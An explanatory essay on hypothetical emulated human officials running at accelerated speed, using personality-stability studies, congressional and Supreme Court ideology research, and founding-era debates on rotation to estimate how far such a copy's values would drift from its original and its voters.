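# Drift of Emulated Representatives: Keeping a Fast-Running Copy of an Official True to Its Original and Its Voters

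## What an emulated representative is and how fast it lives

An emulated representative is a software copy of a human official's brain that holds an elected or appointed office on behalf of a body of people. None exists, but the idea comes from work on whole brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Because the model is software, its operators could copy it, store it, and run it faster or slower than a living brain. An emulated legislator running at ten times human speed would live through ten days of work for each day that passed for the voters.

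Speed is attractive because it gives an official time to read every bill and every objection to it. But people change as they live, and fixed terms of office rest on the assumption that an official will be much the same person at the end of a term as at the start. That assumption is usually fair for a human serving four years, but much weaker for an official who lives for decades between two elections. Drift here means change in an official's values, loyalties or knowledge that takes it away from its original (the human whose brain was copied) or from its constituents (the people it represents).

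### From a brain to a running copy

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the thing it models, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it was gone. This difference matters for public office because a legislator spends much of a term on questions that nobody had raised at the election. A chatbot trained on an official's speeches is a simulation, so voters would have little reason to trust it on a new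 question as they would trust the official.

To make an emulation, researchers would first record the living brain to learn which neurons fire and when. After the person's death, they would fix the brain tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices under an electron microscope, and trace every neuron and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) from slice to slice. Software would do most of the tracing, and people would correct its mistakes. Modellers would then use the resulting connectome, a complete wiring diagram, to build a network of artificial neurons, and tune the network's unknown values until its activity matched the recordings.

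The slicing destroys the brain, so an official scanned this way would leave no living original. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) also expects the first scans to be destructive, and expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers. People who discuss emulated representatives usually assume that the original lives on beside the copy, which would require a nondestructive method that nobody has yet.

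Once a model runs, its operators can save its whole state. This saved copy does not change, and they can restart the emulation from it at any time. An emulation started this way, called a fresh copy, remembers everything up to the moment of saving and nothing after it. Two fresh copies from one saved copy begin with the same memories and habits, then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five minutes of their own time.

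### What existed by late 2026

No one has come close to emulating a human brain, which has some 86 billion neurons. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its nervous system about ten times. The largest whole-brain map so far, of a male fruit fly, covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). For the mouse, the 2025 survey found only one densely reconstructed cubic millimetre of visual cortex. For humans it also found only one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain, in which proofreaders had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

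Recording neurons lags behind mapping them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons individually and simultaneously. The best recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, for minutes or hours at a time.

Working models exist for the fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that steers a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory signals into the brain model and reads commands from a few output neurons. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off itself, and eats. Controllers that the team trained separately supply the leg movements, so the wiring map accounts for only part of the fly's visible behaviour. The release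 of the male fly map later that year prompted many online demonstrations, including one of a fly that appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber model had overtrained on a single track. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or delay, and the simplest models give every neuron identical settings.

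Of the limitations Eon lists, the most relevant to drift is that learning and plasticity, the capacity of connections to strengthen, weaken, grow or vanish with experience, are largely missing. A brain model without plasticity cannot drift, because experience has no lasting effect on it. It would also be useless in a legislature, since it could not remember the previous day's hearing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the short web version of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists what a model needs to count as an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, and a time step fine enough for individual nerve impulses. The list does not include learning. An emulation fit for office would need far more than this minimum, including the ability to learn over years, which would also make it capable of drift.

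Nobody knows how far off human brain emulation is. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says it is "likely a few decades away". Max Schons, who co-wrote the survey, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). Better tracing software has since cut the proofreading cost sharply, but a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model would count as an emulation only if it reproduced the brain's internal causes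 as well as its outputs.

### Subjective time and calendar time

Calendar time is time as clocks and human voters measure it. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it, and the two are related simply:

subjective time = speed × calendar time

If an emulation's speed varies, its subjective time is the sum of the time it lives at each speed. An emulation that runs at human speed for eight hours a day to talk with people, and at ten times human speed (10x) for the other sixteen, lives 8 + 160 = 168 subjective hours per calendar day. That averages 7x, so a four-year term lasts 28 subjective years.

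Suppose technicians copy a legislator's brain when she is 50. The copy takes office at once, runs at ten times human speed without pause, and serves a four-year term. When the term ends, the original is 54, while the copy has lived 40 years since the scan and has 90 years of memories. Each six-week summer recess lasts more than a year for the copy. If it writes to a constituent who takes three days to answer, it waits a month. A ten-minute phone call with a voter takes an hour and forty minutes of its time, unless it slows down for the call.

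| Speed | Subjective length of a four-year term | Subjective wait between two daily news bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 4 years | 1 day |
| 10x | 40 years | 10 days |
| 100x | 400 years | 100 days |
| 1,000x | 4,000 years | 2.7 years |

At 100x, an emulated official experiences a single term as longer than the United States has existed. At 1,000x, the term lasts as long as the time since the Bronze Age, and for most of it the official receives less than one news bulletin every two years.

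The bottom row is Hanson's baseline. He assumes that brain emulations are cheap and uses standard economics and social science to work out what would follow. In his scenario, the typical emulation runs at about 1,000x and has a career of about a subjective century, which takes about five weeks of calendar time. A four-year term at that speed would span forty such careers. Hanson also expects minds to lose their flexibility within a few subjective centuries, so no single emulation could plausibly serve the whole term. A legislator running at 10x would experience 40 years in a term, which is no longer than some human political careers and so can be compared with them.

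Cost may limit speeds at first. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. The 2025 survey's web version estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion arithmetic operations a second. If that is enough to run at human speed, the 10x legislator needs about 100 exaflops and a 1,000x colleague needs about 10,000. Memory would stay at one to three petabytes at any speed. Saving a copy every five subjective minutes would produce about 4.2 million copies over the legislator's term, or several zettabytes if each were saved in full, so a real office would presumably save less often or store only what had changed.

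Hanson writes briefly about politics. He thinks strong central rulers become more feasible, partly because leaders can run faster than the people they lead. He thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring. He is describing a society made up mostly of emulations, where humans live comfortably at the margins with little influence. He expects emulations to cluster into speed classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and the classes to differ in status and culture. The 10x legislator outpaces its human voters by a similar factor. If he is right, even that speed, which is modest by his standards, would put an official in a different culture from the people it represents.

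### What can drift, and from whom

Values are the clearest case. Suppose the original won her seat as an opponent of long prison sentences. Her copy sits on the justice committee for 25 subjective years, reads several thousand case files, and comes to favour long sentences. The voters who chose the copy two and a half calendar years earlier still oppose them.

The copy's loyalties can shift even if its values do not. Over the decades, its closest colleagues are likely to be other fast emulations, because only they can keep up a conversation with it. When a bill on electricity prices sets the computing centres that run emulations against households, the copy may still believe in fairness but find an idea of fairness that favours the computing centres more natural.

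The copy can gain expertise while its knowledge of the district fades or goes out of date. In four calendar years, it may master 40 years' worth of tax law, but unless somebody arranges otherwise, its last walk down the district's main street will be a 40-year-old memory. It may not know what a bus ticket costs or that the hospital has closed.

A copy can also drift from its original while staying close to its constituents, or the reverse. Suppose the original favours a new dam and the district turns against it during the term. If the copy keeps backing the dam, it has drifted from its constituents, and if it changes sides with them, it has drifted from its original. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which kind of drift counts. For an elected office, the constituents seem to have the better claim, though they did vote for a particular person.

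The original may change her mind between the ages of 50 and 54, and the electorate loses some members and gains others, but they have only four years to change while the copy has 40. How much this matters depends on how minds change. If the copy and the original both moved steadily in one direction, at the same rate per year lived, the copy would end ten times as far from its starting point as the original from hers. If their views wandered at random, many of the steps would cancel out, and the copy would end only about three times as far away (the square root of ten). The copy saved on the day of the scan stays fixed, so examiners could at least measure the running copy's drift from a known point.

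Hardly anyone has written about emulated officials. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, comes closest. He describes a state that exhaustively tests the loyalties of a saved copy, staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of it, and replaces each one after a short period of work to prevent "ideological drift". These officials are appointed and short-lived, and voters play no part. The method would preserve whatever values the saved copy held, and Shulman notes that it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. More recent work mostly covers other questions. The 2025 survey leaves out ethical and social questions and the preservation of personality. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on timelines, covers whether emulations could help reduce risk while advanced AI is being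 developed, but not what they might do in the longer run. Evidence on how an emulated official would change therefore has to come from people, especially those who have held office for decades, and to a small extent from AI agents that run for long periods.

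## How much a mind changes over decades

The legislator's copy will live 40 years in office. Nobody has an emulation that could show how much it would change in that time, so the nearest substitute is evidence from ordinary human lives. Psychologists have followed some groups of people for half a century, mostly to study personality, and political scientists have followed others for three decades or more to study opinions.

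Researchers measure two kinds of change. The first is change in how people rank relative to each other, measured by the correlation between their early and late scores. The correlation is close to 1 if the calmest teenagers become the calmest pensioners, and 0 if early scores don't help predict late ones. The second is change in the group's average, measured in standard deviations (about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average). The average can change a lot while everyone keeps their rank, as when a class of children grows taller.

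### Personality over 12 to 63 years

Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, compared 1,795 Americans' answers to a personality questionnaire as high-school students in 1960 with their answers 50 years later. Across ten traits the average correlation was .23, or .31 after correcting for measurement error, so someone who scored above the median on a trait at 16 had roughly a 60 percent chance of still doing so at 66. The group's average scores also shifted, by a mean of 0.63 standard deviations per trait, mostly towards greater calm, responsibility and consideration for others. On any one trait about 40 percent of people changed by more than measurement error could explain, and 98 percent changed that much on at least one of the ten. The sample is biased, since only 56 percent of the people who received the later questionnaire replied, and those who stayed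 in the study had been slightly calmer and more mature as teenagers.

The longest study found even less continuity. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced people born in Scotland in 1936 whose teachers had rated them at 14 on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence. Only 174 of the original 1,208 took part at 77, when they rated themselves and were also rated by someone close to them. No characteristic showed a significant positive correlation over the 63 years. A more elaborate statistical model, which tried to correct for each group's rating habits, found modest continuity in stability of moods (.26) and perhaps conscientiousness (.22). Damian and colleagues attribute much of the low continuity to the method, because each characteristic was measured with a single question and different people did the rating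 at each age. The ratings at 77 support their criticism, since participants' ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with the ratings their friends and relatives gave at the same time.

Both studies begin in adolescence, when people change quickly, while the legislator's copy begins at 50. Harris and colleagues cite a study closer to that case. In 1947, researchers gave 281 middle-aged men the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that psychiatrists use. In 1977, 99 of the survivors completed it again, at an average age of 77. The correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from .28 to .74 across the 13 scales, so some parts of a middle-aged personality evidently last much better than others.

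Over shorter stretches of adulthood, people's personality traits stay fairly stable relative to other people's. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, tested 1,110 Mexican-origin adults up to six times in 12 years on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Correlations between earlier and later scores ran from .66 to .80. All five traits declined slightly on average. Conscientiousness and agreeableness rose in many earlier samples, so the direction of change may depend on who people are and where they live.

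*Personality Stability and Change* (2022) is a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005. Its correlations, which cover 178,503 people, show that personality stability rose through childhood and adolescence and reached a plateau in young adulthood, with little sign of any further increase after 25. This gives little support to the idea that an older official would be safer to copy. A copy made at 50 would probably keep its character about as well, year for year, as one made at 30.

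Voters may not expect this much change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90. Respondents put the Big Five personality traits among the most stable. The researchers then estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, and found that personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, self-esteem and income. Voters who think character is fixed would probably approve a longer subjective term than the evidence warrants.

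### Values and political views

Personality is only a rough guide to the drift that matters most in office, because a legislator could become calmer and more conscientious without changing a single vote. The surveys that Wright and colleagues used contain one item close to a value, the importance of religion in a person's life. It rose by about a third of a standard deviation between ages 15 and 90. Its total movement, counting both rises and falls, was smaller than that of any of the other 31 characteristics measured.

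Political views also last. David Sears and Carolyn Funk (1999) analysed data on Californians with high childhood IQs who reported their politics four times between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement age. The participants' party loyalties and their place between liberal and conservative stayed highly stable. Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing (2020) followed Americans first interviewed in 1965, around the end of high school, and last interviewed in 1997. Most kept their views, but liberals turned conservative more often than conservatives turned liberal. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) compared the answers that the same Americans gave in national surveys a few years apart. Most answers varied around a settled position. Lasting changes of mind were uncommon, and the exceptions included heavily publicised issues such as gay rights.

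So the legislator's party and broad outlook would probably outlast many of its personality traits. But these people spent their decades among families, neighbours and newspapers that helped keep their opinions stable, and the copy will have much less contact with such influences.

### Three models of change

Turning these studies into an estimate requires a model of how yearly changes add up. Two simple models were introduced earlier. If the changes are independent random steps, their total grows with the square root of the years lived, so the copy moves 3.2 times as far as the original. If the mind moves steadily in one direction, the total grows in proportion to the years lived, so the copy moves ten times as far.

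A set-point model adds a pull. Each person has a resting level for a trait, events push the person away from it, and each year the mind keeps only a fraction *a* of the gap. Two scores taken *t* years apart then have the correlation

*r*(*t*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*^*t*

where *c* is the share of the differences between people that comes from their different resting levels. The distance from the start grows in proportion to √(1 − *a*^*t*), which climbs for some decades and then levels off.

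Estimates of *a* differ, largely because measurement error makes people look more changeable than they are. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021), a post on a psychology blog, averages several small early studies and gets .96 a year, or about .65 over ten years. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) corrects later data for unreliable scales and gets more than .99, compared with an older estimate of .98. The table applies these rates to the original and the copy, with *c* set to zero. It gives distance as 100 × √(1 − *r*), a percentage of the typical gap between two strangers from the same population.

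| Correlation after one year | Correlation after 4 years (original) | Correlation after 40 years (copy) | Original's distance from its start | Copy's distance from its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .96 | .85 | .20 | 39% | 90% |
| .98 | .92 | .45 | 28% | 74% |
| .99 | .96 | .67 | 20% | 58% |

The correlations of .28 to .74 among the middle-aged men correspond to yearly rates of .96 to .99, so the table's range suits a copy made at age 50. By the end of its term, the copy would have drifted two to three times as far as the original on a typical personality trait. On the least stable traits, it would differ from the person the voters chose nearly as much as a stranger would.

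Setting *c* to zero probably overstates the copy's drift, because the long studies suggest that people have lasting resting levels. Damian and colleagues recount that in 2005 Fraley and Roberts, who had no study longer than 30 years to draw on, predicted that uncorrected correlations starting in adolescence would level off at about .20 over very long spans. The 50-year result, .23 ± .04, fits that prediction well.

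A model in which scores change only by random steps fits the 50-year data badly. Under that model people grow ever more unlike each other, and a correlation of .31 would mean that scores at 66 were about three times as spread out as scores at 16. In the data, the spread grew by only about a quarter. Most of that growth came from the shorter questionnaire used the second time, which by itself widens the spread by about a fifth. The fixed range of the scales would have hidden part of a threefold widening, but not all of it.

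Movement in a constant direction is harder to dismiss. Earlier studies found that personality shifts by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation in a decade, and Damian and colleagues found about twice that over five decades. They conclude that changes accumulate and that nothing strong pulls people back. Yet a shift that only doubles when the time multiplies by five is well short of proportional, and their average includes traits that hardly moved. With only two measurements, they also could not tell when the change happened or whether some of it reversed. Wright and colleagues, who had yearly data, found that much of it does reverse. The average level of conscientiousness moved a total of 1.9 standard deviations between 15 and 90 and ended only 0.5 above where it started. (Noise in the yearly estimates inflates the larger figure, since every wobble counts as movement.)

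The human data favour a model in which each person's character stays near a set point while following a slow trend shared across people. The copy's individual character would therefore drift much less than ten times as far in its 40 years as the original's would in four. The shared trend would change the copy by closer to ten times as much, but that is ten times a small amount. At the average yearly rate that Wright and colleagues found, extraversion would fall by 0.4 standard deviations in 40 years and by 0.04 in four.

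### Causes of change in a mind that does not age

The set point may depend on a person's circumstances, and an emulation's circumstances would be unlike any in these samples. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, analyses how long institutions could hold fixed values. It lists four causes of change in human values: ageing, social pressure, bodily conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments.

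If an emulation has a simulated body, its operators decide how tired, hungry or ill that body can get. They could hold these conditions steady for 40 years, which would remove one source of drift. But anyone who controls the settings could also change the emulation's mood and perhaps its judgement.

The copy will not age unless modellers deliberately include the slow decay of cells. This could matter a good deal. Wright and colleagues tracked 32 characteristics, and the three with the largest net change between ages 15 and 90 all concern health. Limitations on daily activity rose by almost two standard deviations. Failing bodies may cause part of the fall in extraversion and leisure among old people, and if so, the copy would not show that part. Nobody knows how much of human change comes from biology. Damian and colleagues point out that no study has tracked both genes and experience over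 such a span, but they think a fixed biological programme is unlikely because people differ so much in how they change.

A human legislator who moves away from the district's views hears about it from a spouse, old friends and strangers in shops. The copy will spend its 40 years mostly among other fast emulations, so social pressure will come mainly from them. If the group drifts together, no member will notice much. The human studies don't measure this effect, since hardly anybody in them spent four decades in a small closed circle. On the other hand, Damian and colleagues suggest that people may stay consistent partly because they keep playing the same role, and the copy keeps the same job throughout, with no retirement or widowhood to unsettle it.

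A faster copy takes in more new information and arguments, although news from outside becomes scarce. The copy reads 40 years of evidence and hears 40 years of debate. Forethought explains that this can change values even when nobody intends it, because human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought that experience revises. Goals also depend on concepts, which shift. A legislator who enters office determined to protect "family farms" may learn over 20 years that most farms in the district are family-owned companies with hundreds of employees. The legislator may still want to protect family farms but mean something different by the words.

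So two of the four causes of change in humans would not affect the copy, and the other two would affect it more strongly. The studies cannot separate the effects of the four causes, so they do not show whether the copy would drift more or less than a human who lived the same number of years.

### Whether very old minds go rigid

A mind that stopped changing would also stop drifting, and some people expect old emulations to approach that state. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the most productive age of an emulation between 50 and a few centuries, after which its mind becomes too inflexible for the work and it must end or retire to a much slower speed. His argument rests on an analogy with software, which he defends in *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes a system's content, the parts that people can add to or alter without touching the rest, from its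 architecture, which is everything else. As content accumulates on an architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change, until it is easier to start again. Hanson sees the same tendency in human and animal brains, product designs, species and single cells. On this view, experience would make a mind rigid even if its body never aged.

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees with Hanson. He attributes mental decline in humans to physical damage, such as lost neurons, inflammation and failing hormones, that an artificial mind would not suffer. He also denies that software decays as people work on it. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and it now runs on phones and servers that its first author never had in mind. Its modular design makes this possible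 by letting a programmer replace a sound driver without touching the rest, and Lemire thinks brains have a similar structure. He argues that if Hanson were right, heavily revised software would age faster than rarely revised software, and he believes the opposite is true.

Hanson answers that such systems last because their core architecture suits a stable problem and never has to change. When the problem needs a different architecture, people start over, and they do this far too often for youthful arrogance to be the reason.

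Commenters on the post debated whether the argument applies to brains. One argued that trained neural networks, unlike hand-written programs, keep working after small adjustments and can use old knowledge for new tasks. In this commenter's view, human brains improve for decades at a wide variety of tasks and decline only when all the body's cells do. Someone replied that even networks have some architecture, and that nobody has shown that cell ageing causes all human decline. Another commenter suggested that biology might not explain why some scientists cling to an outdated theory until they die. Opponents attributed this to falling fluid intelligence (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems) and to the incentive to defend a life's work. The reply was that fluid intelligence falls by only about five IQ points a decade on average.

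If experience steadily hardened minds, people's traits should grow more stable with every decade, but *Personality Stability and Change* reports little increase in stability after 25. This is weak evidence against the strong form of Hanson's view, because a person can have a changeable temperament and still be unable to learn a new field, and because biological ageing might unsettle old people's traits while experience hardens them. Humans always age as they gain experience, so an emulation with no cellular ageing would be the first mind in which researchers could separate the two effects.

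Either answer is a problem for a copy that holds office. If Hanson is right, the copy will eventually judge new questions poorly while remaining loyal to its old views, and voters could mistake its rigidity for constancy. If Lemire is right, it will keep learning indefinitely and so remain exposed to whatever drift learning brings. At 10x, the legislator finishes its term with 90 years of memories. That falls inside the wide range in which Hanson places the peak, so his estimate doesn't settle whether the copy would have begun to grow rigid by then.

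### Where the data end

The studies cover at most about 60 years of change, and less for anyone copied in middle age. The 30-year study of middle-aged men covers only the first three calendar years of the legislator's term. At about 16x, a copy would experience 63 years in a four-year term, as long as the Scottish study. At 19x, a copy made at age 50 would leave office having lived longer than the longest human life on record, 122 years. A copy would pass the Scottish study's span in less than eight months at 100x, and in 23 days at 1,000x.

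At speeds up to 10x, the two models in which changes partly cancel give similar estimates, so choosing the wrong one matters little. At higher speeds, their estimates diverge. The next table shows how far the emulated official would move in a four-year term, as a multiple of the distance the original moves. The set-point row uses the middle rate of .98 a year.

| Model | 1x (4 years) | 10x (40 years) | 100x (400 years) | 1,000x (4,000 years) |
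|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | 1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Independent yearly steps | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Constant direction | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The set-point row is reassuring only if the resting level stays fixed for 4,000 years. If the level instead drifts at random by a twentieth of a standard deviation a year, it would typically move about a third of a standard deviation over 50 years, which a study with two measurements per person could hardly distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Over 400 years it would typically move a full standard deviation, and over 4,000 years more than three, which would put the official outside the range of nearly everyone who voted for it.

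## What long-serving human officeholders show

Few people in the personality studies held public office, and office may change a person in ways that ordinary life does not. Americans argued about this in 1787 and 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, which gave senators six-year terms and let them serve any number of terms. The Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution would replace, limited delegates to Congress to three years in any six and let states recall them at any time. Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, wanted to keep both rules.

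### The dispute over rotation

The Anti-Federalists wanted rotation, a compulsory period out of office, partly because they feared corruption, but some of their argument concerned honest officials. In *Federal Farmer, no. 11* (1788), the pseudonymous writer warned that "even good men in office, in time, imperceptibly lose sight of the people." He proposed that legislators who had served four years sit out the next two, so that they would go home, live under the laws they had made, and recover the interests and feelings of their neighbours. He was concerned with small bodies whose members serve long terms far from home. He exempted judges and heads of departments, whose work takes years to learn, and saw no need for rotation in large assemblies that voters elect often and can watch closely.

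Another pseudonymous critic, Brutus, put more weight on the company senators would keep (*Brutus, no. 16*, 1788). He argued that six years in a federal city among the rich and powerful would tend to "wean" them from their constituents, and proposed four-year terms followed by perhaps three years of ineligibility. At New York's ratifying convention that June, Gilbert Livingston moved that nobody serve as a senator for more than six years in any twelve, and that state legislatures have the power of recall. His ally John Lansing pointed out that no state had ever used its existing power of recall, and took this as a sign that the threat alone worked (*Debate in New York Ratifying Convention*).

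James Madison, who supported the Constitution, accepted in *The Federalist 57* (1788) that exercising power can erase the feelings a representative brings to office. But because House members would face voters every two years, he argued, they would have to think about losing their seats before the change had gone far. He added that any law they passed would also bind them and their friends.

In New York, Robert R. Livingston objected that rotation would remove senators just as they had learned the job and would limit whom the people could elect. Alexander Hamilton argued that officials who must leave however well they serve will pursue their own profit rather than the public interest, and that an assembly whose members keep changing can neither carry out long plans nor answer for the results. The Federalists won, and Congress has never had compulsory rotation.

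Madison's argument depends on the official and the voters living at the same speed, because an official's feelings fade in subjective time while elections follow the calendar. At 10x, the legislator's copy passes Brutus's four-year limit in less than five months. Even with a House member's two-year term, it would live 20 years before its first re-election contest. For an emulated representative, it therefore matters a lot whether the Anti-Federalists were right that long service changes people. They claimed that an official's outlook moves away from the voters' and that the official's conduct gets worse, and later evidence can test both claims.

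### Inferring an outlook from votes

Political scientists usually infer a legislator's outlook from votes. An ideal point is the position on a political scale, typically from left to right, that best accounts for how a person votes. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, compare the method to drawing a map from a table of driving distances. The distance between two senators is the share of votes on which they disagree, so two who vote on the same 500 bills and disagree on 200 are 0.40 apart. In the Senate of 1967–68, Alabama's two senators were 0.10 apart, while President Johnson, who announced his position on many votes, was 0.63 from Paul Fannin, an Arizona Republican. Given the distance between every pair, a computer can place everyone on a map that matches those distances as closely as possible.

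Their own method, NOMINATE, works directly from the votes. For each bill it draws a line across the map and predicts that members on one side will vote yes and members on the other side no. The closer a member is to the line, the closer the vote comes to a coin toss. With only one left–right dimension, a simplified version looks like this:

probability of a yes vote = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b*(*x* − *c*)))

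Here *x* is the member's ideal point, *c* is the point where the bill divides the chamber, and *b* measures how sharply it does so. Because *x* and *c* appear in the formula only as a difference, drift is hard to separate from a changing agenda.

Suppose the legislator's copy starts at −0.5, on the lenient side of the scale, and votes on bills to lengthen prison sentences, with *c* at 0 and *b* at 4. It supports about 12 percent of them. Late in its term, it supports 88 percent. The copy may have moved a full point, to +0.5, or it may not have moved at all, if later bills were milder and divided the chamber at −1. Both explanations predict the same votes. To tell them apart, an analyst has to assume that something stayed fixed, and the choice of assumption can largely determine the answer.

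### Congress and the House of Commons

Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* (2015), part of an online archive of congressional votes, gives each member since 1789 one fixed position for a whole career. Those positions correctly predict 88 percent of 15.7 million votes. Guessing that every member sided with the majority would get about two-thirds right, so the fixed positions remove 64 percent of that guess's errors. This is good evidence that most members have a stable outlook, but drift could still account for many of the remaining errors. The archive also enters known party switchers, such as Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, as two different people, which excludes some of the most visible changes from the test.

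McCarty and colleagues relax the assumption and let each member move along a straight line over a career. They still find very little movement, and conclude that members of Congress since the Second World War "die with their ideological boots on". But a straight line would miss a member who moved right for 15 years and then moved back. It would also miss movement shared by the whole chamber, since the map shows only members' positions relative to one another.

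A third set of scores allows more movement. According to Voteview, the program first fits fixed positions, then holds each bill's dividing line constant and re-estimates each member's position in every two-year Congress. *Is Political Ideology Stable?* (Mixon, Sankaran and Upadhyaya, 2019) used these scores to follow members who entered before the 103rd Congress and served without a break until early 2019, at least 25 years. A sizeable share of them, in both parties, had unstable positions. Republicans also grew more conservative over time, even after the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. This resembles the slow shared trend in the personality studies, except that here the trend is shared by members of a party.

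Comparing votes on the same question avoids some of these difficulties. *Consistency versus Responsiveness* (2017) compared members' votes on three major economic policies that Congress voted on repeatedly between 2007 and 2010, as the Great Recession hit their districts, and found that members sometimes changed position. But few questions come back in the same form for 40 years, so this approach works best over short periods.

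Researchers have also asked politicians directly about their values instead of studying their votes. In *The Endurance of Politicians' Values Over Four Decades*, Searing, Jacoby and Tyner (2018) compare how the same members of the British House of Commons ranked a list of political values by importance in 1971–73 and again in 2012–16. The gap of about 40 years matches the length of the copy's term. The rankings were very stable. The researchers conclude that politicians settle their values by their early thirties and largely keep them into retirement. If so, a legislator copied at 50 would be a fairly safe choice.

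This is the best evidence against the Anti-Federalist claim, but it has limits. It covers only people who lived another 40 years and agreed to a second interview. A ranking can also stay the same while its meaning changes, as with the legislator who kept wanting to protect "family farms". A member who ranked equality first both times might have meant public ownership of industry in 1972 and same-sex marriage in 2012.

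Members with stable values can still change how they vote. Stratmann (2000), in *Congressional Voting over Legislative Careers*, found that members of both houses of Congress vote less erratically and less often with their party as they gain seniority. Long service therefore seems to settle members into positions of their own. This is reassuring for voters who chose the person, but those who chose the party label get less of what they voted for as the years pass. A copy running at 10x speed would become a 15-year veteran halfway through the second calendar year of its term.

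Stratmann also found that members change how they vote when redistricting changes their districts. Some of the stability of voting in Congress may therefore come from the districts, which change slowly and keep their members near the same positions. If so, an official with little contact with the district may not be as stable.

### Officials whom nobody can vote out

Justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life and face no election, so they are a better match for a copy that lives 40 years between elections. The evidence about them points the other way. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) estimated each justice's ideological position in each annual term and found that virtually all those serving since 1937 grew more liberal or more conservative. Presidents could count on a new justice to vote as expected in the first term, but most justices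 began to fluctuate soon afterwards. If the copy behaved like a justice, its voters could see the first changes within a few months of the election.

Part of the difference between Congress and the Court may come from the methods rather than from elections. The standard congressional scores assume that members' positions stay fixed, as Voteview's *Member Ideology* explains, while the statistical model behind the justices' scores lets each justice's position shift slightly at random each term. This makes stability easier to find in Congress and drift easier to find at the Court. The agenda problem is also worse at the Court, because the justices choose most of their cases. If a majority keeps taking cases that push the law further to the right, a justice whose views don't change will vote with the liberals more and more often.

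Justices also work under different conditions from members of Congress. A justice reads the best arguments from both sides and has to publish reasons, usually without a party leader counting votes, which makes it easier to change one's mind. An emulated legislator with ten days to think for every day that passes outside might work under conditions closer to a judge's than to those of a member of Congress.

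### Two long careers

Robert Byrd of West Virginia served in the Senate from January 1959 until he died in 2010. Those 51 years are longer than the copy's whole term. On the map that McCarty and colleagues drew, he moved only a short distance between 1959 and 2007. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, first elected to the Senate in 1962, barely moved in 45 years.

Yet Byrd changed his mind about one of the largest questions of his time. In 1964 he spoke for more than 14 hours against the Civil Rights Act, which outlawed segregation in public places and discrimination in employment. He later said he regretted it. The map barely shows how far he moved on segregation, because few later votes in Congress could reveal it. McCarty and colleagues found that they needed a second dimension, mostly civil rights, to account for members' votes from the late 1930s to about 1970. That dimension slowly faded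 after Congress passed the major civil rights laws. Later votes on race mostly concerned spending and fell along the ordinary left–right line, where Byrd's position stayed much the same.

Monitoring an emulated official through its votes would have the same problem. An official's views can change a great deal on an issue that the legislature no longer votes on, and the votes won't show the change until the issue comes up again.

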